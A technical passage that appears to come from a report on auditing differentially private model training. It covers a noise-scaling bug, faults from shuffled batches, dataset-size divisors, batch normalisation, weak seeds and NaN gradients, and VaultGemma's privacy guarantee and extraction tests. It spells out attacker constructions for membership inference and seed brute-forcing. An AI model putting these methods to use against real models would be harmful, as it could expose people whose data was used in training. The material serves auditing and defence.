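The fault was in the code, which averaged the training loss over a batch of 4,096 samples before clipping. Each sample's error signal was therefore already divided by 4,096 when the code clipped it to C₂, but the code set the noise as if the division came after clipping. That noise level would have been correct if one sample could change the averaged gradient by at most C₁ · C₂/4,096, but the clipping only limited the change to C₁ · C₂. The noise was therefore 4,096 times too small for the guarantee.

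Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier projects with very similar errors. Stevens and colleagues accepted the finding and planned to increase the noise to match the theory. Accuracy dropped significantly with the correct noise, so the missing noise probably accounted for much of the method's apparent advantage.

### What is lost

When an attack exceeds the limit on the ratio of TPR to FPR, that limit no longer holds, and neither does anything derived from it. For example, at ε = 0.21, an attacker with a 50% prior should be right in at most about 55% of "member" answers. In the audit, 4,922 of 5,096 such answers (97%) were right.

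Any total ε that includes the faulty release is also wrong. Suppose a hospital sets a total ε limit of 1 and publishes five models, each with a claimed ε of 0.2. If one model really has an ε of at least 2.79, so does the whole set, because an attacker can ignore the other four. The hospital's total of 1 is then wrong, though the other four models keep their own guarantees.

The guarantee for groups was weak to begin with, because its ε grows in proportion to group size. At ε = 0.21, a group of ten records has a guarantee of ε = 2.1, which limits the ratio to about 8, but the ratio for the single canary was already at least 16.

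The audit refutes a claim about a training procedure, so every model trained with the same code and settings loses its stated guarantee, including models that nobody has attacked. Not every record is necessarily exposed, though. The canary was a mislabelled image with an artificial pattern, chosen because it was easy to detect, and an ordinary digit may be much harder to find.

### What the audit leaves unknown

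The true ε may be far above the lower bound of 2.79. If the rest of the proof holds, correcting the sensitivity in the same accounting multiplies ρ by 4,096², or about 17 million, which gives an ε of about 17,700. This is only an upper bound, since the samples in a real network may never reach the clipping limit. An audit with 100,000 runs per side could not have come near it, because even a perfect attack would certify a lower bound of only about 10.2 at 95% confidence.

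A weak audit can make a broken procedure look only slightly worse than claimed. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues audited an implementation with a claimed ε of 1.27 that clipped the average gradient instead of each sample's gradient. Every auditing method they tried detected the error, but the older methods gave lower bounds on ε below 10, so a reader might conclude that some privacy was left. With the Gaussian assumption, the bound was above 35.

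The true ε may also be infinite. Nasr and colleagues trained 2,000 CIFAR-10 models with clipping but no noise, which is not differentially private. They measured ε values between 23.4 and 41.0, depending on the clipping norm. With 2,000 models, no attack could have produced an ε estimate above 44.0. After a violation, an auditor should therefore report "at least 2.79" rather than replace the old ε with the measured one.

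### Finding the fault

The auditor first checks whether the code could be correct despite the result. They choose the canary, threshold and number of runs in advance, then repeat the audit with newly trained models, each with its own random noise. If the test program accidentally gives every model the same random seed, it removes the randomness on which the guarantee depends and can make a correct procedure appear broken.

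If the excess remains, the auditor checks that the two training sets differ in exactly one protected unit, under the neighbour relation the accountant assumes. The whole excess may come from a canary that occurs several times, or from testing a swap against an ε computed for adding or removing a unit. It may also come from access to batches or other information that the analysis treats as secret.

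The next step is to test a single noisy update, which needs no full training runs. The tester fixes the parameters and the batch, then computes the noisy sum many times each with and without the canary. Along the direction of the canary's clipped gradient, the results should form two bell curves with standard deviation σC and centres at most C apart. A thousand draws estimate the standard deviation to within about 4%, and a few would be enough to detect noise that is 4,096 times too small.

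This test is also stricter than a comparison with ε. Suppose σ = 1 and the attack has the same 200 hits and 10 false alarms in 1,000 trials as the earlier example. These results give a lower bound on ε of 2.26, well below the step's ε of 4.38. But they also give a lower bound on μ of 1.16, and a correct step has a μ of at most 1, so the step must be faulty. The Gaussian assumption is safe here because it is part of the claim being tested. When Nasr and colleagues added too little noise, their method caught the error when the true ε was 1.57 and the claimed ε was 1.27, while the older methods missed it even when the true ε was 2.17. They warn that testing one step will probably miss errors in how the code samples its batches.

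If the step fails, the tester compares the sums before noise is added. Removing one sample should change the clipped sum by at most C. Tramèr and colleagues suggest a simpler check. If one sample can change the batch gradient by at most s, the gradient of a batch of B samples can't be longer than B · s. In the code they audited, this limit was 0.01 for each layer, and the gradients exceeded it.

Cebere and colleagues automate the comparison for longer programs. Their tool runs the program on one dataset and records the input and output of every function that adds noise. It then reruns the program on a neighbouring dataset with the same random numbers, but makes each noise function return its recorded output. Both runs should follow the same path, and only the inputs to the noise functions may differ. If a program doubles a count but adds noise for a sensitivity of 1, adding a record changes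 the input by 2, and the tool identifies the faulty call. A change anywhere else means private data influenced a part of the program that should not depend on it.

With this approach, Cebere and colleagues found 13 privacy violations in an audit of 12 open-source libraries, although they stopped at the first bug in each implementation. They report that most violations come from the code around the noise functions, not the functions themselves. Their tool can miss errors that the chosen datasets do not trigger, and it does not explain why an input changed too much.

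If the step and the sums are correct, the auditor checks the accounting next. This means recomputing ε from the σ, q and number of steps that the run used, preferably with a second accountant, and counting every use of the private data. One library in the same study ran two noisy computations on a column but counted only one against the privacy budget, so the true privacy loss could be twice the reported ε. If the accounting is also correct, the proof itself may be wrong.

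### After the model is public

The owner of a published model cannot reduce what existing copies reveal about the training data. Adding noise to the parameters or moving the model behind a query service may protect against new attackers, but not against those who already have the original.

The owner can sometimes calculate a new, valid ε without retraining, provided the code ran an algorithm that an accountant can analyse, even if it wasn't the intended one. In the planted-error experiments described earlier, setting the noise for half the clipping norm raised the true ε from 8 to 22. An owner who finds this mistake can publish 22 as the correct ε. For the backpropagation code, recalculating gives an ε of about 17,700, which is valid but too large to protect anyone in practice.

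Rerunning the accountant helps only if the code did what the new analysis assumes. If the code shuffled the data, a Poisson accountant gives the ε of a different training procedure, however precise its arithmetic. Google Research compared how much noise fixed, Poisson-sampled and shuffled batches need at ε = 5 in a model that predicts ad clicks, but its figure for shuffled batches relied on a lower bound on the privacy loss, so they may need more noise than it reported. To choose the right analysis, a model's owner needs records of how the run formed its batches, what it clipped and how much noise it added. If the noise came from a generator with only a few possible seeds, an accountant that assumes fresh Gaussian noise cannot give a valid ε.

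Retraining with corrected code gives the new model its own guarantee, but an attacker who has both models can combine them, so the total ε includes the true ε of the faulty release. The new run must also start from parameters that do not depend on the private data. If it starts from the faulty model, its guarantee covers only what the new steps reveal, and anything the faulty model memorised may remain.

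The owner should also withdraw the old ε and tell others who use the code. Cebere and colleagues reported their findings to the libraries' maintainers and gave them 60 days to fix the errors before publishing the details. Until a valid analysis exists, the owner can publish the measured lower bound but cannot give the people in the data an upper limit.

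## Which departures from the analysed algorithm make the true epsilon larger?

The faulty backpropagation code added too little noise by mistake. People training models also depart from the analysed algorithm on purpose, usually to save time or memory, while the accountant still computes ε for the analysed version. Some of these departures change the true ε by a few per cent, and others leave no useful guarantee.

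### Shuffled batches

The usual accountants assume Poisson subsampling, but most training code shuffles the dataset and splits it into equal-sized batches. Poisson subsampling needs fast random access to the whole dataset. It also produces batches of varying size, and common tools recompile the training program whenever the batch size changes.

A small example shows what an attacker gains from shuffling. Suppose one epoch has 100 batches of b records, with σ = 1 and C = 1. The target's clipped gradient has norm 1, and every non-target record's clipped gradient is its exact negative. Along the target's direction, a batch without the target sums to −b. The target's batch sums to −b + 2, or to −b + 1 if a blank record replaces the target. Adding b to each noisy sum gives the attacker 100 numbers, of which 99 are centred on 0. The remaining one is centred on 2 with the target and on 1 without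 it.

If the attacker answers "member" when any of the numbers exceeds 5.9, the TPR is 48 in a million and the FPR is 0.66 in a million. At δ = 10⁻⁵, these rates require an ε of at least 4.1, while the Poisson accountant gives 0.73.

The attack works because such a high number usually comes from the batch that holds the target's place, whether or not the target is in the data. The attacker therefore knows which batch to look at, and amplification by subsampling depends on the attacker not knowing this. Under Poisson subsampling, a number of 5.9 is more likely to be noise from a batch without the target, so it is only about 3.2 times as probable with the target in the data as without it.

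*Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extends this kind of attack from one epoch to many. If the trainer shuffles once and keeps the order, the target's batch has the same position in every epoch. The attacker can then average the numbers for each position across epochs, so training for E epochs has the same effect as dividing σ by √E. Shuffling again before each epoch prevents this averaging, but reaching a moderate ε can still require much more noise than the Poisson accountant calculates.

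### How much shuffling costs in practice

Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, audited shuffled training and found an ε up to four times the claimed one. Annamalai and colleagues took 101 combinations of σ, batches per epoch and epochs from two papers, one on image classifiers by Soham De and colleagues and one on language models by Xuechen Li and colleagues. The first paper states that its authors shuffled the data but accounted for Poisson subsampling, and the code for the second uses a data loader that shuffles. For each combination, Annamalai and colleagues simulated noisy batch sums on the worst-case dataset described above, ten million times. In about two thirds of the settings, the measured ε was well above the claimed one. The table shows the largest gap for five of the datasets:

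| Training data | σ | Batches per epoch | Epochs | Claimed ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 3.00 | 11 | 168 | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| Places-365 (photographs) | 1.00 | 440 | 509 | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.79 | 117 | 10 | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| Persona-Chat (dialogue) | 0.82 | 254 | 30 | 2.99 | 11.08 |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.73 | 781 | 50 | 3.00 | 12.73 |

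The language models have the largest gaps, probably because their trainers used little noise. Nobody attacked the published models in this test. Annamalai and colleagues chose each threshold using the same scores they reported, which may explain the small excess on CIFAR-10 but is unlikely to explain a fourfold one. The example with 100 batches involves no sampling error, and its ε is more than five times the claimed value. Their audit of the same setting measured an ε of 4.01.

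The true ε for the MNLI settings lies between the measured 12.7 and about 87. The upper figure assumes that the attacker knows the order of the records. Each epoch then counts as one step with noise multiplier σ, which gives a shift of √50/0.73 ≈ 9.7 over 50 epochs. Shuffling the records cannot raise ε above this figure, but Chua and colleagues found that the existing proofs for shuffling often do no better than assuming a known order.

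Annamalai and colleagues also audited real DP-SGD on 10,000 Fashion-MNIST pictures of T-shirts and trousers. With batches of 100 and claimed ε values of 1, 2 and 4, they measured 3.46, 4.66 and 5.78. Their attacker inserted the target's gradient and an opposite gradient into every batch that did not hold the target's place. When the attacker could insert only the target's gradient, the measured ε never exceeded the claimed ε, because nothing marked the target's batch. Larger batches also narrowed the gap. At a claimed ε of 1, they measured only 0.96 with batches of 1,000, although they suspect more runs would reveal a larger value.

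Two shortcuts in the shuffling code leak more. Some data loaders shuffle only within a small buffer, so a record near the start of the file always lands in one of the first few batches. Other code cuts the data into batches first and then shuffles the batches, so the target always shares a batch with the same records. An attacker who gives those records one gradient and everyone else the opposite one can identify the target's batch immediately. Annamalai and colleagues tested both on 10,000 shopping records with batches of 100:

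| Procedure | Measured ε at a claimed 0.1 | At a claimed 0.2 | At a claimed 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all records, then cut into batches | 0.09 | 0.31 | 1.80 |
| Shuffle within buffers of 1,000 records | 0.29 | 1.12 | 2.51 |
| Cut into batches, then shuffle the batches | 1.00 | 1.86 | 3.06 |

The third procedure reaches ten times the claimed ε when the claim is 0.1. The two shortcuts were tested against different attackers, but full shuffling gave similar figures against both. A search of public code on GitHub found the third procedure in 290 files, compared with about 10,800 files that shuffle first. Those files are mostly for ordinary training, so the search does not show how often this mistake occurs in private training.

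### Sampling methods that match the accounting

Chua and colleagues show how to use Poisson subsampling on hardware that needs batches of equal size. The trainer sets a maximum batch size B, somewhat above the expected size. If a batch has more than B records, the code drops some at random, and if it has fewer, the code adds blank records with zero weight. The result differs from exact Poisson subsampling only if some batch overflows. If P is the probability that a given batch overflows, this adds at most

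T · (1 + e^ε) · P

to δ over T steps. Suppose that ε = 5, T = 10,000 and the expected batch size is 1,000. A maximum of 1,280 then adds less than 10⁻¹⁰. To avoid random access, each record draws at random the numbers of the batches it will join, and many machines then sort the records by batch number in parallel.

On about 46 million records of online advertisements, this method gave about the same accuracy as shuffling when both used the same σ. At ε = 5, shuffling gave worse predictions than this method, even with the least noise that could achieve that ε. Shuffling did slightly better at large ε, where it can need less noise than Poisson subsampling, probably because a record can by chance join several Poisson batches in one epoch but only one shuffled batch.

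Another option is balls-and-bins sampling, which assigns each record to one random batch per epoch, independently of the other records. As with shuffling, every record appears once per epoch, but the target's presence no longer affects where the others go. In the example with 100 batches, all the numbers are centred on 0 unless the target is present, in which case one is centred on 1. A number of 5.9 then raises the odds of membership only about as much as under Poisson subsampling. Batch sizes still vary, so the code still needs padding. The accounting is also harder, because a target in one batch cannot be in any other batch of that epoch.

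Chua and colleagues cite work by Christian Lebeda and colleagues showing that drawing a fresh random batch of fixed size at every step gives a weaker privacy guarantee than Poisson subsampling.

### Dividing by the size of the data

Dividing the noisy sum by a fixed number does not change epsilon, but many programs divide by the expected batch size, N · q, where N is the number of records in the private dataset. Adding the target changes the divisor to (N + 1) · q, so every entry of the averaged gradient contains slightly less noise.

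The difference is far too small to see in one parameter, but a model with n parameters provides n independent samples of the noise. An attacker can estimate the noise level to within a relative error of about 1/√(2n), and the target changes it by about 1/N. On a dataset where all the gradients are zero, the shift is therefore about

μ ≈ √(2n)/N

in each step, and √T times that after T steps. The formula contains neither σ nor the target's gradient, so adding more noise does not help. The table uses two of the model sizes studied by Wang and colleagues:

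| Parameters | Records | Shift after one step | Shift after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,010 | 60,000 | 0.004 | 0.12 |
| 26,010 | 5,000 | 0.05 | 1.4 |
| 1,485,217 | 60,000 | 0.03 | 0.9 |
| 1,485,217 | 5,000 | 0.34 | 10.9 |

Wang and colleagues prove the same pattern, in which the leakage grows with the number of parameters and shrinks with the size of the dataset. They audited single steps of four published methods on datasets of four and five images from CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. All four exceeded the ε that their accounting implied. These tests were close to the worst case, because the datasets were tiny and the noise multiplier of 10 made the claimed leakage very small. For the full 60,000 images of MNIST, they only calculated the effect. Dividing by the expected batch size still noticeably weakened the guarantee for one step, though the claimed leakage of such a step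 is already tiny.

Dividing by each batch's actual size leaks less when q is small, because that size varies at random and the target is rarely in the batch. For this version, Wang and colleagues found a guarantee close to the claimed one on the full datasets, even with q = 0.7.

Opacus, Meta's library for private training, has used both methods. According to Wang and colleagues, versions 0.12 and 0.13 divide by the actual batch size, versions 0.14 and 0.15 divide by the expected size, and versions 1.0 to 1.5.4 divide by the expected size rounded down to a whole number. Cebere and colleagues traced the problem to the function that prepares a model for private training, which computes the expected batch size from the length of the private dataset. They count this as a violation for small datasets, and note that a similar report more than two years earlier had not led to a fix. In an earlier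 audit, the Opacus accountant gave an ε of about 1.2 on a small dataset, where the measured value was about 2.5. The audit found no gap on large datasets.

That audit used models with few outputs, and Wang and colleagues argue that its reassuring result does not apply to large models. Rounding the divisor down can also make the noise level more sensitive to a single record. With q = 0.005, adding one record to a dataset of 140,199 raises the divisor from 700 to 701, so the noise level changes by one part in 700 instead of one in 140,000. For the model with 26,010 parameters, the formula then gives a shift of 0.33 per step and 4.6 after 200 steps. With σ = 10, the accountant's shift for those 200 steps is about 0.007.

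However, only one dataset size in 200 lies at such an edge when q = 0.005. At other sizes, adding a record leaves the divisor unchanged, and the guarantee holds as stated. A trainer is therefore unlikely to encounter the problem by accident, but differential privacy has to hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets.

The problem also depends on whether the dataset's size is secret. Under zero-out or replace-one neighbours, both datasets have the same size, so the divisor is the same and leaks nothing. Many papers publish the number of training records anyway, and an attacker who knows all the other records can then tell from that number whether there is one more. This hardly matters for MNIST, but a hospital with a few hundred patients may want to keep the number secret.

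The trainer can fix this with almost no downside by choosing a round number as the divisor in advance. Any difference from the true batch size then has the same effect as a change in the learning rate. Cebere and colleagues recommend that libraries ask the user for the dataset size or, if it is secret, estimate it with noise and count the estimate's privacy loss toward the budget. Opacus users can also choose a setting that skips the division.

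### Clipping that does not separate the samples

The sum of the clipped gradients has sensitivity C only if removing one sample leaves all the other gradients unchanged. Batch normalisation, a common layer in image classifiers, breaks this condition. It subtracts the batch mean from each sample's values and divides by the batch standard deviation, so every sample's gradient depends on the whole batch. Removing the target can then change each of the other clipped gradients by up to 2C. In a batch of 100, the sum can change by up to C + 99 · 2C = 199C, while the noise is calibrated for a change of at most C.

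The figure of 199 is a worst case, because real gradients would rarely all move so far in the same direction. Batch normalisation also stores running averages of the data in the model, and DP-SGD adds no noise to these averages. Private models normally use layers that normalise each sample separately, which may be why the private models in the soybean exercise had different normalisation layers from the others.

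With some losses, such as those used in contrastive learning, the loss on one sample depends on the others in the batch. For example, a model may learn to match each image with its own caption rather than with the other captions in the batch. Clipping the gradient of the target pair's loss then does not limit the target's influence on the gradients of the other pairs. A trainer can instead clip a single gradient for the whole batch, but the noise then no longer shrinks relative to the average gradient as the batch grows, which lowers accuracy.

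Microbatches cause a smaller error. To save memory, some programs split a batch into groups, average the gradients in each group and clip the average. Suppose C = 1 and a group contains two samples with gradients (2, 0) and (−10, 0). Their average, (−4, 0), is clipped to (−1, 0). Without the second sample, the clipped average is (1, 0), so removing one sample moves the sum by 2C instead of C. If the privacy accounting uses C, its σ is twice the real value and the true shift is double the calculated one, as it was for the replace-one attack in the previous section.

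The error can be larger if the code fills the groups in order. Adding a record near the start of the batch shifts every later record by one place, so each later group exchanges a member and can move by up to 2C. With ten groups, the sum can move by up to 20C. Assigning each record to a group independently of the others avoids this.

### Mixed definitions of neighbours

An add-or-remove guarantee of (ε, δ) implies a replace-one guarantee of (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ), because replacing a record is a removal followed by an addition. A replace-one guarantee does not imply any add-or-remove guarantee, because a procedure can satisfy it while publishing the exact number of records.

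The reported ε can be wrong when one program uses both kinds of neighbour. Suppose a trainer first estimates the average of the data with a replace-one ε of 1, treating the number of records as public. The trainer then runs DP-SGD with an add-or-remove ε of 2 and reports a total of 3. Under replace-one neighbours, the total may be as high as 1 + 2 · 2 = 5. Under add-or-remove neighbours, the first step may have no guarantee, so the trainer can't derive a total.

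Cebere and colleagues found unclear definitions in many of the libraries they examined, and one error in an implementation of JAM, an algorithm that produces synthetic data. JAM scores statistics by the difference between two errors to choose which to measure. Replacing a record can move each error by 2, in opposite directions, so the score can change by 4. The library's code used a smaller value, although the original research code had the right one. They recommend that the accountant require the user to name the kind of neighbour, as Google's accounting library and Tumult Analytics already do.

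### Faults in the numbers

The proof assumes perfectly random noise with unlimited precision. A computer generates noise from a seed, and a 32-bit seed allows only about 4.3 billion noise sequences. An attacker who sees one update and knows the other records can regenerate the noise for every seed and subtract it, along with the other records' clipped gradients. The correct seed leaves the target's clipped gradient if the target was in the batch, and zero if it was not. At a million seeds per second, the search takes about 72 minutes, whatever the value of σ. Using the same seed on several machines is also dangerous, because subtracting one machine's result from another's cancels the noise. A cryptographic generator with a long, secret seed that differs on each machine prevents both attacks in practice.

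Rounding can also reveal the sum to which the noise was added. Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, which are close together near zero and further apart at larger values. After rounding, some results can occur with one sum but not with a neighbouring one, so such a result reveals whether a record was included. Ilya Mironov showed in 2012 that the last digits of a noisy statistic can expose the exact answer. The attack needs those digits, so it probably threatens a published final model less than a system that releases every update. Drawing the noise from a fixed grid of values and rounding the sum to the same grid removes the problem.

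An attacker can exploit a much cruder numerical fault without knowing the noise. Programs represent undefined results as NaN ("not a number"), and any comparison with NaN is false. If a gradient's length is NaN, the test "is this gradient longer than C?" returns false, and the code leaves the gradient unclipped. Adding NaN to the sum turns the whole update into NaN. A single record with an undefined entry can thus destroy the model, and anyone can see from this whether the record was in the data. Cebere and colleagues found that Opacus and several other libraries did not handle NaN or infinite inputs properly. The trainer can prevent this by replacing any undefined or infinite gradient with zero before clipping.

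### Training runs that nobody counts

An ε for one training run does not cover the other runs the trainer used to choose its settings. In the example from Abadi and colleagues, one run has a shift of about 0.25 and an exact ε of about 0.95. If a trainer makes 20 such runs and publishes all the models, the shift grows by a factor of √20 to about 1.1, and ε rises to about 5.

Publishing only the best model may leak less than publishing the results of every run, but it can leak just as much. Suppose each run has an ε of 0.5, and including a target with a wrong label raises the probability of a poor model from 38% to 62%, a ratio of e^0.5. If the trainer makes ten runs and publishes the best model, that model is poor only if all ten are, which happens in 0.87% of cases with the target and 0.006% without it. The ratio is about 148, or e^5, which is also the limit when the trainer publishes all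 ten results.

This example is contrived, and accuracy on a large validation set usually depends very little on one record. Still, the published ε does not cover the choice unless the trainer accounts for it. Jingcheng Liu and Kunal Talwar proved in 2019 that drawing the number of runs at random avoids most of the extra privacy loss. For procedures with δ = 0, publishing the best of a random number of runs raises ε to at most about three times its value for one run. The trainer can also choose the settings on public data, which does not increase ε.

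### Testing a library by recording and replaying

The record-and-replay tool of Cebere and colleagues, described in the previous section, works well for DP-SGD because both of its runs have the same parameters at every step. Their gradient sums should therefore differ only by the target's clipped gradient, which has length at most C. Batch normalisation or microbatches can make the difference larger. The developer also adds a check that values that should not depend on private data, such as a divisor, are equal in both runs. The test needs only a few hundred artificial records and runs like any other software test.

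Some of the 13 violations in 12 libraries came from understating the sensitivity. SmartNoise, for example, clipped the values in a dataset and then computed its statistic from the original values. Others came from using private data as if it were public. The logistic regression in IBM's Diffprivlib reads the list of possible labels from the data, so one person with a rare label can change the list. In Synthcity, one setting reduced the noise to zero.

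Not all the errors weakened privacy. In SmartNoise SQL, a missing logarithm made the accountant's result far too large, so the program fell back on a more conservative formula.

Among the DP-SGD libraries, Opacus failed because of its batch size. Apart from that and the NaN problem, Cebere and colleagues found no fault in its private training function. They found no violation in Google DeepMind's JAX Privacy and report none in TensorFlow Privacy, although their table of results omits TensorFlow Privacy.

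The tool would miss several of the departures in this section, as well as errors that its test datasets do not trigger. It gives both runs the same random choices, so it cannot detect a seed that is easy to guess. It would also pass code that shuffles batches but clips correctly, because the error is in the accountant's assumption about how the batches were formed. It does not cover tuning runs, which take place outside the program under test.

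## What does the guarantee cover when the protected unit is one sample?

Even when the code and the accounting are correct, an ε computed for one sample limits only what an attacker can learn from that sample's presence. A person may have contributed hundreds of samples, a long document may be split across several, and a secret may appear in many. An attacker who wants to know whether Alice's data was used at all can look for the combined effect of all her samples on the model.

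The trainer therefore has to choose a privacy unit. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual options. Example-level privacy protects one record, which for text may be a whole document or a single paragraph, and user-level privacy protects everything one user contributed. A unit can also be larger than a user, such as all the patients of one hospital, or smaller, such as everything a user wrote in one month. The paper recommends user-level or larger units where possible, and warns that ε values for different units are generally not comparable.

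### From one unit to several

A guarantee for one unit implies a weaker one for a group. Suppose Alice contributed two records. Let P₂, P₁ and P₀ be the probabilities that an attacker answers "member" when the training data contains both records, one of them, or neither. Each dataset is a neighbour of the next, so

P₂ ≤ e^ε · P₁ + δ and P₁ ≤ e^ε · P₀ + δ

Putting the second inequality into the first gives

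P₂ ≤ e^(2ε) · P₀ + (1 + e^ε) · δ

Repeating the step for k units turns (ε, δ) into

(kε, δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1))

The guarantee for one sample also covers a group of k records, but with a larger ε. *Private Counting of Distinct and k-Occurring Items in Time Windows* (2022) gives a form of this property, called group privacy, in which ε grows in proportion to k. The limit on the ratio of TPR to FPR therefore grows exponentially with k. If ε = 1 for one record, the limit is 2.7 for one record, 148 for five and about 22,000 for ten.

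The formula's limit is somewhat loose even when we know nothing about a procedure except ε. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) derives the exact limit for k copies of a record when δ = 0 by applying both the ratio limit and the mirror limit at each step of the chain, instead of multiplying ε by k at the end. For two copies at ε = 1, the largest possible advantage is 0.63, whereas the formula uses ε = 2 and gives a limit of 0.76.

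Group privacy is simpler for Gaussian guarantees. Dong and colleagues prove that a shift of at most μ for one unit implies a shift of at most kμ for k units.

### VaultGemma's guarantee

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters that it trained from scratch with DP-SGD on a dataset of 13 trillion tokens. The model's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

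Google built the sequences by sampling documents from many sources, with more weight on better sources. One document could enter the training data up to seven times, although for most sources the number was below three. The software then packed short documents together and split long ones. Two identical sequences count as two separate units, so the guarantee for a repeated text is the group guarantee:

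| Copies | ε | δ | Largest TPR at FPR 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.7% |
| 2 | 4 | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.5% |
| 3 | 6 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 40% |
| 4 | 8 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 99.97% |
| 7 | 14 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | Over 99.999% |

Applying both limits at each step, as Che, Xu and Yuan do, lowers the figure for four copies to 92%. For seven copies, the bound rules out almost nothing at this FPR.

A document can fill many more protected units than it has copies. A document of 5,000 tokens fills at least five sequences, so seven copies fill at least 35. Short documents, by contrast, share a sequence with other text. VaultGemma's accounting uses zero-out neighbours, which are datasets that differ by one blanked sequence. Removing a short document but keeping the text around it replaces the sequence with a different one. This takes two zero-out steps, so the formal guarantee for a short document that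 occurs once can be ε = 4 instead of 2.

### How loose the group bound can be

Group privacy works for any procedure because it ignores how the procedure works, so it can greatly overstate the leakage of DP-SGD. In *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, Ganesh (2024) instead computes the group guarantee from σ, q and the number of steps. Under Poisson subsampling, each of the k samples joins a batch independently, so the number in the batch follows a binomial distribution. In the worst case, their clipped gradients all have norm C and point the same way, so they shift the sum by C times that number. The accountant can then add up the privacy loss over the steps as it does for one sample.

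Ganesh tested this on a run of 2,000 steps with q = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The exact ε grew almost in proportion to the group size k, even when ε reached about 50. The ε from the general conversion grew exponentially. To reach the same δ for the group, the conversion must start from a far smaller δ for one sample, which raises the ε that it multiplies by k. At σ = 1, the software library TensorFlow Privacy returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more, because the required δ was too small for its arithmetic.

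VaultGemma's published settings allow a similar rough estimate. The run had 100,000 steps, a noise multiplier of 0.614 and an expected batch of about 518,000 sequences. If the 13 trillion training tokens made about 12.7 billion sequences, the sampling rate q was about 4 × 10⁻⁵. The Gaussian approximation from the section on accounting then gives a shift μ of about 0.047 for a sequence that appears once and 0.33 for one that appears seven times. At an FPR of 0.1%, the best attack would find about 0.3% of the members that appear seven times, although the group bound would allow an attack to find nearly all of them.

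The approximation can understate leakage when σ is this low, but it becomes more accurate as the number of steps grows. Even if the shift were twice the estimate, the TPR could reach only 0.7%. The published ε is much larger than these figures suggest because it must hold at a δ of about one in ten billion, so it reflects outcomes that almost never happen.

Repeating a sample still weakens its protection. By the same estimate, about 21 copies raise μ to 1, and about 64 copies raise it to 3, where Dong and colleagues consider almost no privacy to be left. Popular web text can easily occur that often.

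### From membership to secrets

For a language model, people often worry less about membership than about extraction, in which an attacker gets the model to reveal a secret from its training data. Che and colleagues show how the same inequality limits this. Let κ be the chance of guessing the secret correctly without the record that contains it. If the secret occurs in one unit, an attacker with access to the model succeeds with probability at most

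e^ε · κ + δ

In the proof, S is the set of outputs for which the attacker's guess is correct. A model trained without the record gives the attacker no new information about the secret, so κ replaces the FPR. If the secret appears in several units, the group values of ε and δ replace the single-unit values.

Under VaultGemma's guarantee, a single guess at a random four-digit code that occurs in one training sequence succeeds at most 0.07% of the time, compared with 0.01% without the model. The limit rises to 4% if the code occurs in three sequences and to 30% if it occurs in four. For a random nine-digit number, the limit is only 0.12% even with seven sequences. A group bound can therefore protect a secret that is hard to guess, even when it allows any true positive rate for membership inference at an FPR of 0.1%.

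For a secret that nobody could guess, only the δ term remains. It is about 0.015% for eight sequences, 46% for twelve, and over 100% for thirteen or more.

### Two tests of VaultGemma

To test whether VaultGemma could reproduce its training data, Google researchers gave it 50 tokens from each of about one million training samples and compared its continuation with the next 50 tokens. They counted exact matches and near matches, in which up to 10% of the tokens differed. *VaultGemma* reports no detectable memorisation of either kind, while every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some. If there were no matches at all, the true rate for such samples is below about three in a million at 95% confidence.

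Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested harder cases, using 100-token strings that occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of English text. In each string, the first 50 tokens had only one continuation anywhere in the Pile. After filtering, 14,460 strings remained. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly. Gemma 2 2B, which Google trained with a similar recipe but without privacy, completed 10.9%, and Llama 3.2 1B, a model of VaultGemma's size, completed 10.7%. With five attempts per string, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8% and Gemma 2 2B's to 13.6%.

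Both results can be right because the tests used different kinds of text. Most samples in Google's test were probably rare strings. Diwan and colleagues chose frequent ones, and a string that occurs five times in the Pile may occur hundreds of times in a corpus many times larger. In one example, VaultGemma received the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a 40-digit hexadecimal code that identifies a file, and produced the second half, which a random guess would match with a probability of about one in 10²⁴.

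If every string were impossible to guess and occurred in at most eight training sequences, the group bound would allow about two completions on average among the 14,460 strings. VaultGemma completed about 1,100, or 7.6%. If the guarantee holds, most of the completed strings must therefore have occurred in more than eight training sequences or been easier to guess.

The experiment does not show a violation. It measures extraction, whereas showing a violation would require comparing training runs that differ in one sequence. The training corpus is not public, so nobody outside Google can check whether or how often each string occurred in it. Diwan and colleagues state that VaultGemma's guarantee does not cover their attacks. They also sent the model 200 short prompts asking for contact details. Two answers matched real people's public information, but the researchers do not treat this as evidence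 of memorisation.

Sinha and McKenna (2025) describe the guarantee similarly in Google's announcement of the model, also titled *VaultGemma*. They write that the model "essentially does not know" a private fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can generally provide a fact that many sequences contain. They add that user-level privacy would be a better choice where the data clearly maps to users.

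### When near-duplicates blur membership

Repeated text is rarely identical. News agencies distribute one story to many sites, which change the headline or cut a paragraph, so it is unclear what it means for an article to be in the training data.

In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned many copies of the language model Pythia-2.8B on news articles and attacked them with LiRA. They set the attack's threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, using models that had seen neither the target article nor any variant of it. When they tested models that had trained on a variant but not on the article itself, LiRA labelled 99.7% of the absent articles as members. For articles without variants, the false-positive rate stayed at about 1% to 2%.

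This does not conflict with any ε because, as in the earlier hospital example, the attack would output "member" whether or not the target was in the training data. But it matters for a publisher who uses membership inference as evidence of copying, because the attack may show only that the model was trained on some version of the story.

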